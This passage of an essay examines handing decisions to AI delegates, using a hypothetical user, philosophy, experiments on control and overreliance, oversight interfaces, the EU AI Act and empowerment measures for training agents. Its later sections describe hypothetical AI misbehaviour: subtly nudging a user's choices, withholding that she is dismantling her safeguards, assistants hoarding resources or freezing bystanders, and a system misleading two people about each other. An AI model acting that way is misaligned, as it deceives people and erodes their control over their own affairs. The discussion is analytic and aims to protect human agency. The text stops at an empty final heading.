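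The comparison with physics is incomplete because physics doesn't predict what Rosa will choose and arrange her options accordingly. Parents who let their sixteen-year-old plan her own holiday are a closer comparison. They could plan it better and can probably guess where she will go, but the plan is still hers because they don't interfere. So a better judge can leave someone real decisions by holding back, which is a reason to want a restrained delegate rather than to hand everything over to one.

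### What Mill and Tocqueville feared

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill accepts that someone could be "guided in some good path" without choosing it, but asks what he would then be worth as a human being. Mill was writing about people who follow custom, which he warned may rest on narrow or misread experience and, even when sound, may not suit a particular person. A superhuman delegate that knew Rosa well could avoid both problems. But Mill also thought that people who follow a good and suitable custom merely because it is the custom do nothing to develop themselves. Choosing a plan of life takes observation, foresight, judgment and the firmness to stick to a decision, and he thought these abilities, like muscles, improve only with use.

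Defenders can use the comparison with muscles to support delegation. Machines now do most heavy lifting, and people who want to be strong go to the gym. Similarly, Rosa could exercise her judgment on chess or on a gardening club's committee. Lifting a weight builds muscle even if nobody needed it moved, but judgment may not develop the same way, because part of what people learn from a serious decision is how to choose when a mistake would matter. Still, if Rosa leaves her paperwork to the delegate and writes an opera, she is probably using more of her powers than before, and Mill would have little reason to object.

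He also imagined machines in human form that built houses, tried court cases and even said prayers, and thought replacing actual people with them would be a considerable loss. Rosa isn't being replaced, but one difference between these examples matters for her. A house is just as good to live in if a machine built it, but it is hard to see how a machine could pray in someone's place.

In *Democracy in America*, the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville feared a government that would be "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would provide for people's needs, manage their main concerns and spare them the trouble of thinking. Unlike a parent, who prepares a child for adulthood, it would keep people in childhood permanently. They would put up with this by consoling themselves that they had elected their own guardians.

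Rosa's delegate differs from Tocqueville's government, which imposes the same detailed rules on everyone and forces them to obey. The delegate fits itself to one person, who can dismiss it. But Tocqueville's worry about habit doesn't depend on force. He thought that people who stop managing their own affairs gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves, and then make poor use of the rare elections they still vote in. He was even inclined to think freedom more necessary in small matters than in great ones, if people could be sure of one without the other, because small matters come up every day.

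This challenges the most natural compromise, in which the delegate handles the small decisions and Rosa keeps the large ones. If Tocqueville is right, she will be out of practice when a large one arrives. He offers no test of this, and heads of government seem to be counterexamples, since they leave their meals and travel to their staff and can still make grave decisions. But they make grave decisions every week, while Rosa, like Tocqueville's voters, may face one only every few years.

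### Achievement when better help is always available

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the worry further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a "solved world" where technology can do every practical task better than people can. He calls it shallow redundancy when nobody needs to work for a living, and deep redundancy when people's other activities lose their practical purpose too. People would not need to exercise for their health if a drug had the same effect, or to study if a machine could supply the knowledge, and machines might do much of the work of raising children better than parents.

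Bostrom thinks people living such a life could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. Some tasks would keep a purpose because other people care who does them.

Critics reply that some of the best human achievements aren't like golf. A researcher who finds a treatment helps people who are ill. If AI systems had already found every treatment, she could only rediscover one as an exercise, and that would be a real loss to her. But it would be odd to ask patients to wait ten years for a drug so that a person could discover it.

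Chess shows that an achievement can keep its value even when someone else can do better. Computers have beaten the strongest human players since the 1990s, but people still play chess and admire its world champions. Players protect the achievement by banning outside help during a game, and a loss seldom harms anyone else. Rosa can also refuse help with her cello practice. But if she refuses help with choosing her father's medicines and makes a mistake, he may suffer for it.

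Access to a better judge also changes what people are responsible for. Nobody blames someone for missing a drug interaction that no one could have known about, but once a reliable delegate can check for it in a second, deciding without it looks negligent. A doctor who skipped a cheap and accurate test because she preferred her own judgment wouldn't deserve praise for her independence. So when mistakes would harm other people, deciding for oneself may still have some value but be hard to defend.

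### What people give up to decide for themselves

People may keep a decision for themselves because they expect, sometimes wrongly, to do better than anyone else. To find out whether they value deciding for its own sake, experimenters have to separate that motive from the expectation of better results.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured in two stages whether people value holding a decision right for its own sake. In the first stage, a participant had the right to make a decision that affected her own earnings and another participant's. She could keep the right or pass it to the other person, and she stated the minimum effort the other would have to put in for her to pass it on. More effort meant a better chance of success. At that minimum, keeping the decision and giving it up should be equally attractive to her. Each option also amounts to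 a gamble with known chances and payoffs, and in the second stage she valued the two gambles on their own, with no decision attached.

Suppose a participant is indifferent between keeping a decision and giving it up, but values the gamble from keeping it at $10 and the one from giving it up at $11. If she cared only about the payoffs, she would value both gambles equally, so she must have wanted the extra $1 as compensation for no longer deciding. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond what the rights could earn them.

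Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked people to bet on either themselves or a partner answering a quiz question correctly. Participants separately estimated the chances of each, so the researchers could allow for overconfidence. Based on those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had wanted only to maximise their money, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

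In the 2012 working paper by Owens, Grossman and Fackler, which has somewhat different figures, participants saw each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chances before they knew they would be betting. They then chose whether a $20 prize would depend on their own answer or a partner's, seeing only their own estimates. Most choices of the worse bet came when the two chances were within 10 percentage points of each other. Once the gap exceeded 20 points, people almost always took the better bet. On average, those who followed a consistent rule would accept a chance of winning 3 to 6 points lower to keep control, depending on the method of calculation, though a few would accept a lower chance to avoid it.

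In the earlier example of 100 choices, Rosa was right 80 times and her delegate 95 times. Few of these participants would have accepted a 15-point lower chance of being right in order to rely on themselves. But the experiment measured how much people want their money to depend on their own performance, since the partner only answered a quiz question and didn't choose anything for the participant. People might accept a much larger drop in accuracy to decide for themselves where they live.

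People's reasons for wanting to decide for themselves also matter. *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023) found that people who valued decision rights more also had a stronger preference for self-determination, but dislike of paternalism was not a significant motive. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that a wish for authorship may explain why people in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's experiments accepted an algorithm once they could adjust it slightly.

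Keeping control can also leave other people worse off. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. They played one game with an adviser AI that recommended moves, one with an AI that commented on their own proposals, and one with a delegate AI that could act for them, all using the same underlying model. More people preferred the adviser (44%) than the delegate (19%), but the groups' total gains rose significantly only when delegates were available. With the other two kinds of help, people often changed or ignored good suggestions. Delegates' proposals also raised the gains of players who weren't using AI by 21.6%. The experiment didn't establish why people preferred the adviser, and some may not have trusted the delegate.

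Trust seems to matter a great deal to how much people want to delegate to AI. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, each extra point of trust in an AI agent was associated with wanting about 0.47 points more automation on a five-point scale, after adjusting for other factors. Each extra point of worry about a less fulfilling life was associated with wanting only 0.08 points less. Whether a task affected people's long-term well-being or identity made no clear difference to how much automation they wanted. So people may resist handing over decisions mainly because they doubt the AI is good enough, in which case their resistance will fade as it improves.

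None of this settles whether Rosa would lose anything. Owens and colleagues observe that money lost through overconfidence is easy to call a harm, but money given up for control is harder to judge. If Rosa just enjoys deciding, a loyal delegate can count that enjoyment as a benefit and leave her the decisions she likes. On Mill's view, though, she would lose something by not choosing even if she didn't miss it, and no measure of what people will pay can test that.

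### Choosing an insurance policy

The case for a better judge is very strong here. In a 2017 study, the economists Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor examined the health plan choices of 23,894 employees at an American firm. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how they shared costs, and most employees chose one that was financially worse than another available plan, a mistake Rosa's delegate would never make. Someone might, for example, pay $600 more in premiums to lower the most they could owe by $500, which leaves them at least $100 worse off whether they are ill or well. The employees' choices cost them the equivalent of 24% of their premiums.

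Critics can give few reasons for Rosa to choose such a plan herself. Choosing it might exercise her judgment, as Mill would want, but so would almost anything else she did that afternoon. Even so, in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, respondents wanted no automation in 18.7% of answers about personal finance and full automation in 17.0%.

Rosa does have something to contribute. Suppose one policy costs $900 a year more but would pay for a nurse at home, while the cheaper one covers only a care home. The delegate can estimate her chance of needing either, but she has to tell it how much she dreads leaving home. Once she has done that, she loses almost nothing by leaving the rest of the decision to the delegate.

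### Raising a child

Rosa's brother has a seven-year-old daughter, Clara. A defender of leaving decisions to a delegate can make a stronger argument about decisions that affect her than about those that affect only the decider. Clara never agreed to put up with her father's mistakes so that he could develop his faculties. If his delegate can detect from her schoolwork that she is dyslexic a year before anyone else notices, he would wrong her by refusing to let it examine that work.

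Suppose a friend has been cruel to Clara, and her father reads out the delegate's reply word for word. The reply may be wiser than anything he would have said. But she came to him partly to find out what he thought, and he hasn't told her. If she later asks why he sent her to a particular school, "the delegate chose for us" is a poor answer, because she expected him to be thinking about her.

In *Family Values* (2014), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift ask why children shouldn't go to whichever adults would raise them best. They argue that parents and children both have a strong interest in a close relationship in which the parent uses his own judgment on the child's behalf, and that parents need only be good enough. Their argument supports Clara's father in handling bedtime himself, even if a delegate would do it slightly better. It doesn't justify refusing the delegate's help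 with her reading, because he can accept that help and still be the one who reads with her.

### Casting a vote

The argument from better results is weaker for a single vote, because one vote hardly ever changes an election. Rosa's delegate could study every candidate for a thousand hours and the country would almost certainly get the same government. How well the delegates choose matters only if many people hand over their votes, and then it also matters whether the delegates make the same mistakes.

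In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed mathematically how a majority can be more reliable than its individual voters. If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all use delegates running on one model that is right 95% of the time, and the delegates all err together, the majority will be right only 95% of the time, even though every vote is much better informed. Human voters don't err independently either, since many of them believe the same false reports, so this doesn't prove that elections should stay as they are. But it gives some support to Mill's view that a society benefits when people try different ways of living. Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring leading models from different companies to agree on a plan before governments hand power to them. This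 is meant to stop any one company from imposing its values, but it would also partly guard against shared mistakes.

Elections also settle questions without an agreed right answer. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results, and notes that nobody demands a popular vote on which cancer treatments to develop. But people broadly agree on what a cancer treatment is for, while they disagree about how much to tax the rich or whether to go to war. Those who lose a vote on such questions may accept the result partly because their fellow citizens, as equals, decided against them. They have less reason to accept it if those citizens never considered the question. A citizen who has never asked how her delegate votes has hardly taken part, unlike one who tells a proxy how to vote.

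### Which decisions lose their value

An insurance policy is worth the same to Rosa whoever chose it. Other decisions are valuable partly because of who made them. If her delegate concludes she should forgive her father and sends him a kind letter in her name, he may feel better, but she hasn't forgiven him. Promises, apologies and declarations of love are similar. A delegate can advise her on these and even find better words, but it can't make the commitment for her.

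When a decision affects other people, Rosa can ask whether learning who made it would change what they feel they received. Her insurer wouldn't care, but Clara would care whether her father had thought about her. This test can fail because people can be wrong about what they are owed. For example, a patient might dislike learning that software chose their dose, even though it was the right dose.

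The test doesn't help with choices that mostly concern Rosa alone, such as whether to change her religion or give up her career. These are the choices Mill had in mind. People who think a good life consists of good experiences will see no loss if the delegate chooses well, while people who think it is partly something a person does will see a large loss, even if Rosa is happy. It is hard to find an argument that would convince both sides, but the second view seems closer to how most people think about their own lives. Few parents, for example, would be satisfied to hear that their grown-up child was healthy, rich and cheerful but had never made an important choice.

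The value of making your own choices can still be outweighed. If Rosa were about to give all her savings to a fraudster, it would be little comfort that the choice was hers. A decision can also be worth making yourself for the practice, as Tocqueville thought of small matters, even if someone else could make it just as well.

Rosa loses nothing if the delegate arranges the details of the move to her father's city, and her father won't mind who found the flat. But moving to be near him while he is dying also shows him that he matters to her, and it shows this only if she made the choice herself. He might mind learning that she came because she read a recommendation to move and could find nothing wrong with it.

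## Rules and interfaces that keep the principal deciding

Rosa's father would have less reason to mind if she had worked out for herself that she wanted to come. Her delegate's designers could have made that more likely, but every way of doing so takes some of her time, and most can become another button she presses without thinking.

### Sorting decisions

Rosa can consider only about 15 choices a day, so she has to save her attention for the ones that deserve it. One approach sorts choices by how much is at stake and how hard they would be to undo. Wang and colleagues note that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, proposes matching checks on agents to these two things. Their own study of agent failures led them to conclude that people need controls between handing over a whole task and doing it all by hand. Rosa's might look like this:

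| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little at stake** | The delegate acts and keeps a record (a dental appointment) | The delegate acts within a limit she has set (a non-refundable train ticket) |
| **A lot at stake** | The delegate tells her first, then tries it (a new savings account) | Rosa decides (giving up her flat) |

Price is a poor guide to which box a choice belongs in. A message telling Rosa's father that she is moving costs nothing, but she can't take it back without hurting him. Sending her records to a new clinic, redirecting her post and selling a wardrobe each look minor, but together they amount to moving out. Rosa would do better to reserve whole subjects for herself, such as where she lives and what happens to her father, along with any step that leads towards a decision about them.

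The delegate would still have to recognise which choices fall under those subjects. Rosa can check by looking at ten randomly chosen "minor" decisions a month, which takes about 20 minutes. If the delegate puts one decision in a hundred in the wrong box, the chance that she sees at least one such mistake within a year is

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%.

She would also have to realise it was a mistake. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways an agent can mishandle a task. The failures the users considered most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice.

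### What people say they would keep

The survey that Wheeler and colleagues ran between April and July 2026 gives some idea of where people would draw these lines. Each respondent judged nine of 45 possible uses of an agent, one from each of nine areas of life, rating how much of the task the AI should do from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Average ratings ran from 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication down to 1.95 for physical health and 1.51 for mental health. People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of all answers and none of it in 16.0%, a share that rose to 31.8% for mental health.

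Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps authority over the decisions that matter. One respondent wanted an agent to find suitable appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". In about a quarter of the written answers, people asked the AI both to do the work and to help or collaborate. But people can want help without wanting to make the final decision, and few explicitly asked to make it. The rest may have assumed they would, or may not have cared.

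The survey provides little evidence about why people want to keep authority, because its open question asked how the AI should work and went only to those willing to use it. Distrust is probably part of the reason, since people rated their trust in an AI agent alone at an average of 3.02 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for a person and an AI working together. Preferences also varied by task. People asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments, but asked for help or collaboration in 91.9% of answers about support in emotional distress. Rosa's move involves both kinds of task. The survey also used hypothetical scenarios, and most respondents already knew AI well.

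After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that how much collaboration people thought a task needed did not predict how much of it they wanted automated. A single slider from "manual" to "automatic" would therefore not capture both. Rosa may want the delegate to do nearly all the work of a move but still want to decide on it herself.

### Approving a plan

Rosa could approve one plan for the move instead of sixty separate steps. A plan shows what the steps are for, which may partly explain why Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual actions. Approving one plan also takes less of her time. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, John Horton and Peyman Shahidi found that agents work most efficiently when people group tasks and step in at the start and the end.

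A mistaken assumption in the plan, such as the $20,000 cushion, could affect all sixty steps, and Rosa would get no second chance to notice it. A plan for her should therefore state its main assumptions, its maximum cost, the first step she couldn't undo, and when the delegate must come back to her.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Designers can also make people think before they accept a recommendation, for example by asking them to answer first. This is called cognitive forcing, and it became popular partly because explanations turned out to be a weak safeguard. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked it less, and it mostly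 helped those who enjoy thinking hard.

Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* mentions an experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused among 373 participants. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing made overreliance worse in some studies.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make people think critically about an AI's plan. In the study, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to say what the AI had assumed at some step of the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

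People who considered the AI's assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The paper presents this as a success for the assumptions question, but neither group differed reliably from the people who clicked "Proceed". After the researchers adjusted for the task and for differences between people, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question. Users also found the what-if question more helpful, so how much Rosa likes a safeguard would be a poor guide to whether it works.

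It still makes sense to ask for Rosa's view first, because her delegate has had two years to establish its credibility and she may accept its suggestions even when they are wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

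If Rosa writes down her own answer first, she can at least compare it with the delegate's. How much this helps may depend on how confident she is. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which someone answered a problem and then saw that the AI disagreed. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident and 35.9% of the time when they had been most confident. Only 27 people took part, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. But it suggests that if the delegate asks Rosa about her father before she has thought about the question, she will write something down and then abandon it. The delegate should give her a few days, and preferably a visit, before it asks.

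Asking Rosa for her own view first could also make her cling to a worse answer, which matters more the better the delegate is. These experiments mostly used tasks in which the AI could be plainly right or wrong. Rosa's question depends partly on what she wants, so writing down her view may help her more than it helped people looking for errors in a plan, but we can't tell from these results.

### Alternatives and second opinions

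A delegate can offer Rosa three options and still leave her no real choice, if two are there to make the third look good. The delegate would help more by showing her an option it rejected and the assumption behind the rejection, such as the spare room and its guess about her cushion.

Suppose Rosa has picked her delegate's recommended option every time for a year. Either the delegate knows her very well, or she has just been following its recommendations. To find out, she could have it sometimes present the options in random order without a recommendation, on matters where a poor choice does little harm. If she then picks the option it would have recommended much less often, she has been letting it decide for her.

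A second adviser can suggest options the delegate never considered. It should run on a different company's model, since two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. It should also see the letters and the accounts without the delegate's page, or it will mostly be checking the page. Using this adviser means showing her father's letters to another company, which she may not want to do.

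Two advisers who agree can also be harder to resist than one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studies this pressure to conform among people who get advice from several AI systems at once. It separately measures how often they switch to a correct answer and how often they keep their own correct answer when the advice is wrong. A second AI adviser that usually agreed with Rosa's delegate might lead her to correct more of her mistakes but also to abandon more of her correct answers. Her brother knows less than either machine and would like her to pay for the nurse, but he is a useful adviser because he was never likely to produce the same list as the delegate.

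### Permissions that lapse, practice and waiting

Delegation grows partly because permissions last until someone withdraws them. If they expired, doing nothing would return decisions to Rosa. But if she has given 40 permissions and each lasts 90 days, she will face about three renewals a week and will soon approve them without thinking. She could instead let them all expire on the same day each year. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 80 minutes, and she would see the whole arrangement at once, which she never did as it grew. Any permission she didn't renew would revert to "ask me first". The permission to order her medicines would need a month's grace period, so that she wouldn't run out if she forgot to renew it.

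Rosa also needs enough skill to take decisions back from the delegate. For one month a year, she could book her own appointments and prepare her own questions for the consultant, while the delegate stepped in only to prevent serious harm. Some things would go less well that month. The exercise would be wasted if she spent the month filling in forms and never asked what her treatment was for, or if the delegate corrected every mistake without telling her and she thought she had managed well.

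Cooling-off periods, which give people time to change their minds, work better before an action than after it. If Rosa has 14 days to confirm the move, she stays at home unless she decides to go, whereas with 14 days to cancel it she would move by default, and by then her father would be expecting her. She could lose a good flat because of the delay, but the delegate can often hold one while she waits. Renee Gosline at MIT has presented research in which well-placed friction of this general kind improved results with little loss of efficiency.

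### A protocol for Rosa's move

The table below shows how the move might go if the delegate used these designs together. The last column lists the tests each step helps meet: (1) whether a different wish would have led to a different outcome, (2) whether Rosa understands what is at stake, (3) whether the wishes are her own, and (4) whether she can take the decision back.

| When | What happens | Tests |
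|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | Rosa reserves decisions about her home and her father. The delegate may gather information about them but may not act. | 1 |
| Day 1 | The delegate shows her the letters that worried it and says which matters have deadlines. It recommends nothing. | 2 |
| Days 2–7 | She visits her father. Then she writes down what she wants for both of them, which way she leans and how sure she is. | 1, 3 |
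| Day 8 | Her brother and a second AI adviser see the letters and her accounts, but not her note or the delegate's views. Each suggests options. | 2, 3 |
| Day 10 | The delegate presents the full list, including the spare room, with the best case for each option and the assumptions behind it. She ranks them before it gives its own view. | 1, 2 |
| Day 14 | She approves a plan to rent near her father for three months. The delegate may spend up to $4,500 and may not give up her old flat. Its permission lapses on day 110. | 1, 4 |
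| Days 15–105 | She lives there. For one month she deals with his doctors herself. | 2, 4 |
| Day 106 | She rereads her first note and a record of how often the delegate brought up her father. Then she chooses to stay, go home or try another option. | 1, 3 |
| The next 14 days | If she chose to stay, the delegate waits. It gives up her old flat only if she confirms her decision at the end. | 4 |

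This is a lot of work for a decision that the delegate could have settled quickly. If it takes 15 hours of Rosa's attention, her 30 minutes a day would cover about 12 such decisions a year and nothing else. Trying one option also makes another harder to afford. After paying $4,500 in rent for the trial, she would have $13,500 left instead of $18,000 if she then adapted the bathroom for her father. The trial also uses some of her father's remaining time, which matters more than the money, but she would spend most of those months near him.

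The protocol can't make her think. If she writes "whatever you think best" on day 7, the delegate should ask whether she wants more time or wants to hand over the decision. If she hands it over knowing what it is about, she has at least made a second-order decision, which is more than she did when she approved the page.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require a few of these safeguards in "high-risk" AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. For systems that identify people remotely by their bodies or faces, two people must separately confirm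 a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

None of this applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the first date from 2 August 2026 when they amended the Act this year, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

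The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear that suppliers will treat the duty as just posting a notice, when people also over-rely on AI because they are tired, overworked or using a badly designed screen. A warning on Rosa's approval page would satisfy that reading and probably change nothing. They also suggest that the rule may reflect a choice to accept some human error so that decisions don't shift to machines, which is close to what someone who values authorship would want from it.

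Even so, the rule would do little for Rosa. It covers only high-risk agents, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, and a general personal delegate may not count as one. The Act also requires "deployers" to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Recital 13* excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes from being a deployer, so nobody would have to arrange oversight of her delegate. The rule also aims only to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a delegate that settles her in a pleasant flat near a good clinic may threaten none of them.

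Technical standards could fill in some of the detail. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* urges the committee drafting them to say how people can oversee agents that act on their own.

### Safeguards people can switch off

Rosa could switch off every safeguard in her protocol, and many people in her place would. Most active users of Claude Code's command-line version have similarly turned off or cut back its permission requests at some point. Dropping a safeguard can be sensible if it interrupts someone every day and never catches anything. But a safeguard against rare mistakes will look useless most of the time.

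Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT, applies Thomas Schelling's 1978 essay on self-management, which treats a person as having competing interests, to AI delegates. In Schrage's example, a finance chief preparing to announce results wants to question every assumption, but by midnight is exhausted and wants seventeen open decisions gone. An agent told to "clear the queue" serves whichever interest is dominant when the instruction is typed. Schrage proposes a charter that states which of a person's interests the agent may represent, what it may decide and what it must bring back. He would also hold each proposed decision and the reasoning behind it for review before the agent acts. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes this work as theoretical.

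Rosa could bind herself by making safeguards quick to tighten and slow to loosen. British gambling sites do this with deposit limits. A lower limit takes effect as soon as possible, but a higher one takes at least 24 hours. If Rosa's delay were 14 days and she asked at midnight to abolish her cooling-off period, it would end only if she still wanted that two weeks later. She never gives up control, so Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery doesn't apply.

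Such a delay still lets an earlier Rosa restrict a later one who may know better. Schrage warns that an agent aligned with what someone wanted yesterday can lock her into being that person. If Rosa has changed her mind after serious thought, a two-week wait does her little harm, but a two-year wait would be much harder to defend. Emergencies need an exception, but a capable delegate will nearly always be able to give a good reason for making one. Rosa could require her brother to agree to any exception, if she is willing to let him know that much about her affairs.

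She could also avoid the delay by switching to a rival delegate that doesn't have one. To prevent that, her bank or landlord would have to enforce the delay too, for instance by refusing to accept notice on her flat until the 14 days had passed. Companies have little reason to offer a delay if customers prefer products without one.

Binding herself in advance protects Rosa well against tiredness and haste, which usually pass within two weeks. It protects her much less against a gradual change in what she cares about. Over five years she might remove the safeguards one at a time, waiting out each delay and confirming every request. By then the delegate might be the only one able to notice the pattern, and whether it told her would depend on how its developers had trained it.

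## Training delegates to protect human agency

If a developer trains Rosa's delegate only to do what she wants, it may never point out that she has been removing her safeguards one by one over the years, because she wanted each one gone. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue more generally in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI systems that aim only to satisfy people's intentions will leave people with less and less control over their future, even if the systems are truthful and don't seek power for themselves.

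Mitelut and colleagues start from the claim that people's intentions come partly from outside, including from the AI systems they use. A system whose task is to win people's approval can either satisfy their difficult wishes or simplify those wishes, and simplifying them is often easier. People may not notice, because they can feel in control when they aren't, and the paper finds no evolved mechanism that reliably protects them from this loss. It concludes that developers should add a separate term for agency to the system's objective, and make the penalty for closing off people's goals large enough that gains elsewhere can't easily outweigh it. Mitelut and colleagues admit that nobody could compute every action's effect on everyone's future agency, and suggest checking actions against basic human rights as a practical start.

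They illustrate the danger with a simulated person who chooses 10,000 times among four options that pay equally well in the long run. When only random events changed how much she valued each option, she went on choosing all four. They then added an AI adviser that slightly raised the value of whichever option it recommended. Each nudge was 200 times smaller than the random influences, but one option gradually crowded out the others.

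This can happen because random influences mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random pushes of size 1, up or down, a value is typically about 100 from where it started. The same number of nudges of size 1/200, all in one direction, move it by 50. In the simulation, each nudge also made the favoured option more likely to be recommended next.

The simulation assumes that small influences accumulate and that nothing counteracts them. Real people get bored and have friends who disagree with them, and in Velez and colleagues' experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot barely changed opinions. The claim about simpler wishes also depends on how developers score the system, since scoring a delegate only by Rosa's present standards does little to reward it for changing them.

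*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The users consistently linked long-term use to gains in their own agency, but the paper cautions that these perceived gains may not turn into lasting abilities. A developer who wants to protect agency therefore needs a measure that doesn't rely on asking people how they feel.

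### Counting choices in bits

The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed one in 2005, called empowerment. It uses mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A person's empowerment is the maximum mutual information between her actions and the later state of the world:

empowerment = max *I*(actions; later state).

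The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If Rosa can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no answers to pick one of eight. With two outcomes she has 1 bit, and if every button on her phone books the same flat, she has none. If she chooses between two outcomes but gets the wrong one 10% of the time, her empowerment drops from 1 bit to about 0.53.

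Empowerment appeals to developers because a delegate can increase Rosa's without knowing what she wants, so it needn't predict or influence her reflective wishes. But the measure doesn't account for how much her options are worth. A choice among eight curtain fabrics gives her 3 bits, while a choice between moving and staying gives her 1. The measure also includes options she doesn't know about or understand, because it is based on the most she could do. And it counts commitments as losses. If Rosa promises to look after her father, she gives up other ways of spending the year, so a delegate that preserved her empowerment would discourage her from promising anything.

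Increasing one person's options can also reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained simulated assistants to help a user move around a small grid that a bystander was also using. The assistants could move boxes, and some could freeze the bystander for three steps. The study compared them with a randomly acting assistant across 400 random layouts. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment left the bystander with less influence than the random assistant did in 27% to 56% of cases, depending on their abilities. For assistants that guessed the user's goal and pursued it, the range was 49% to 96%, and the highest rate came from those that could freeze the bystander.

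Yang and colleagues also tried giving the user's and the bystander's empowerment equal weight. In 106 layouts where a one-sided assistant had harmed the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment 52% of the time and made no significant difference otherwise, but the user reached fewer goals. If Rosa's delegate were similarly one-sided, it might reserve every respite-care place in her father's city to keep her options open, leaving none for other families.

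### A measure built on goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026) designed another measure to correct some of these faults in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They take a wide range of goals a person might have and estimate her chance of reaching each one if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and limited knowledge. They raise each chance to a power greater than 1 (they suggest squaring it), add up the results and take the logarithm to base 2. As before, someone who can be sure of reaching any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits. Squaring rewards reliability. Two goals that Rosa is certain to reach give her 1 bit, but four goals that she has only an even chance of reaching give her none, because 4 × (½)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

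This measure also keeps menus short. Suppose Rosa picks the option she wants 88% of the time from a menu of two, 60% of the time from a menu of six and 28% of the time from a menu of twenty. Her power is about 0.6 bits with two options, 1.1 with six and 0.6 with twenty. A delegate that maximised this measure would show her about six options, whereas one that maximised the 2005 measure would show her as many as it could.

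An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), included a small experiment in which a simulated person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door. A robot tried to increase the person's power without knowing about this goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. People would want this behavior from a delegate, but Rosa's life is far more complicated than a grid with one door.

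The newer measure still counts every goal equally, so the curtains remain a problem. It also gives Rosa full credit for things she can do only through the delegate. She could forget how to run her affairs and still score highly, as long as the delegate obeyed her. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging dependence by making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random. They also warn that such a system might mislead people about one another if this helped them reach more goals. It might tell Rosa that her brother was about to pay his share, and tell him the same about her, so that both paid.

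### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

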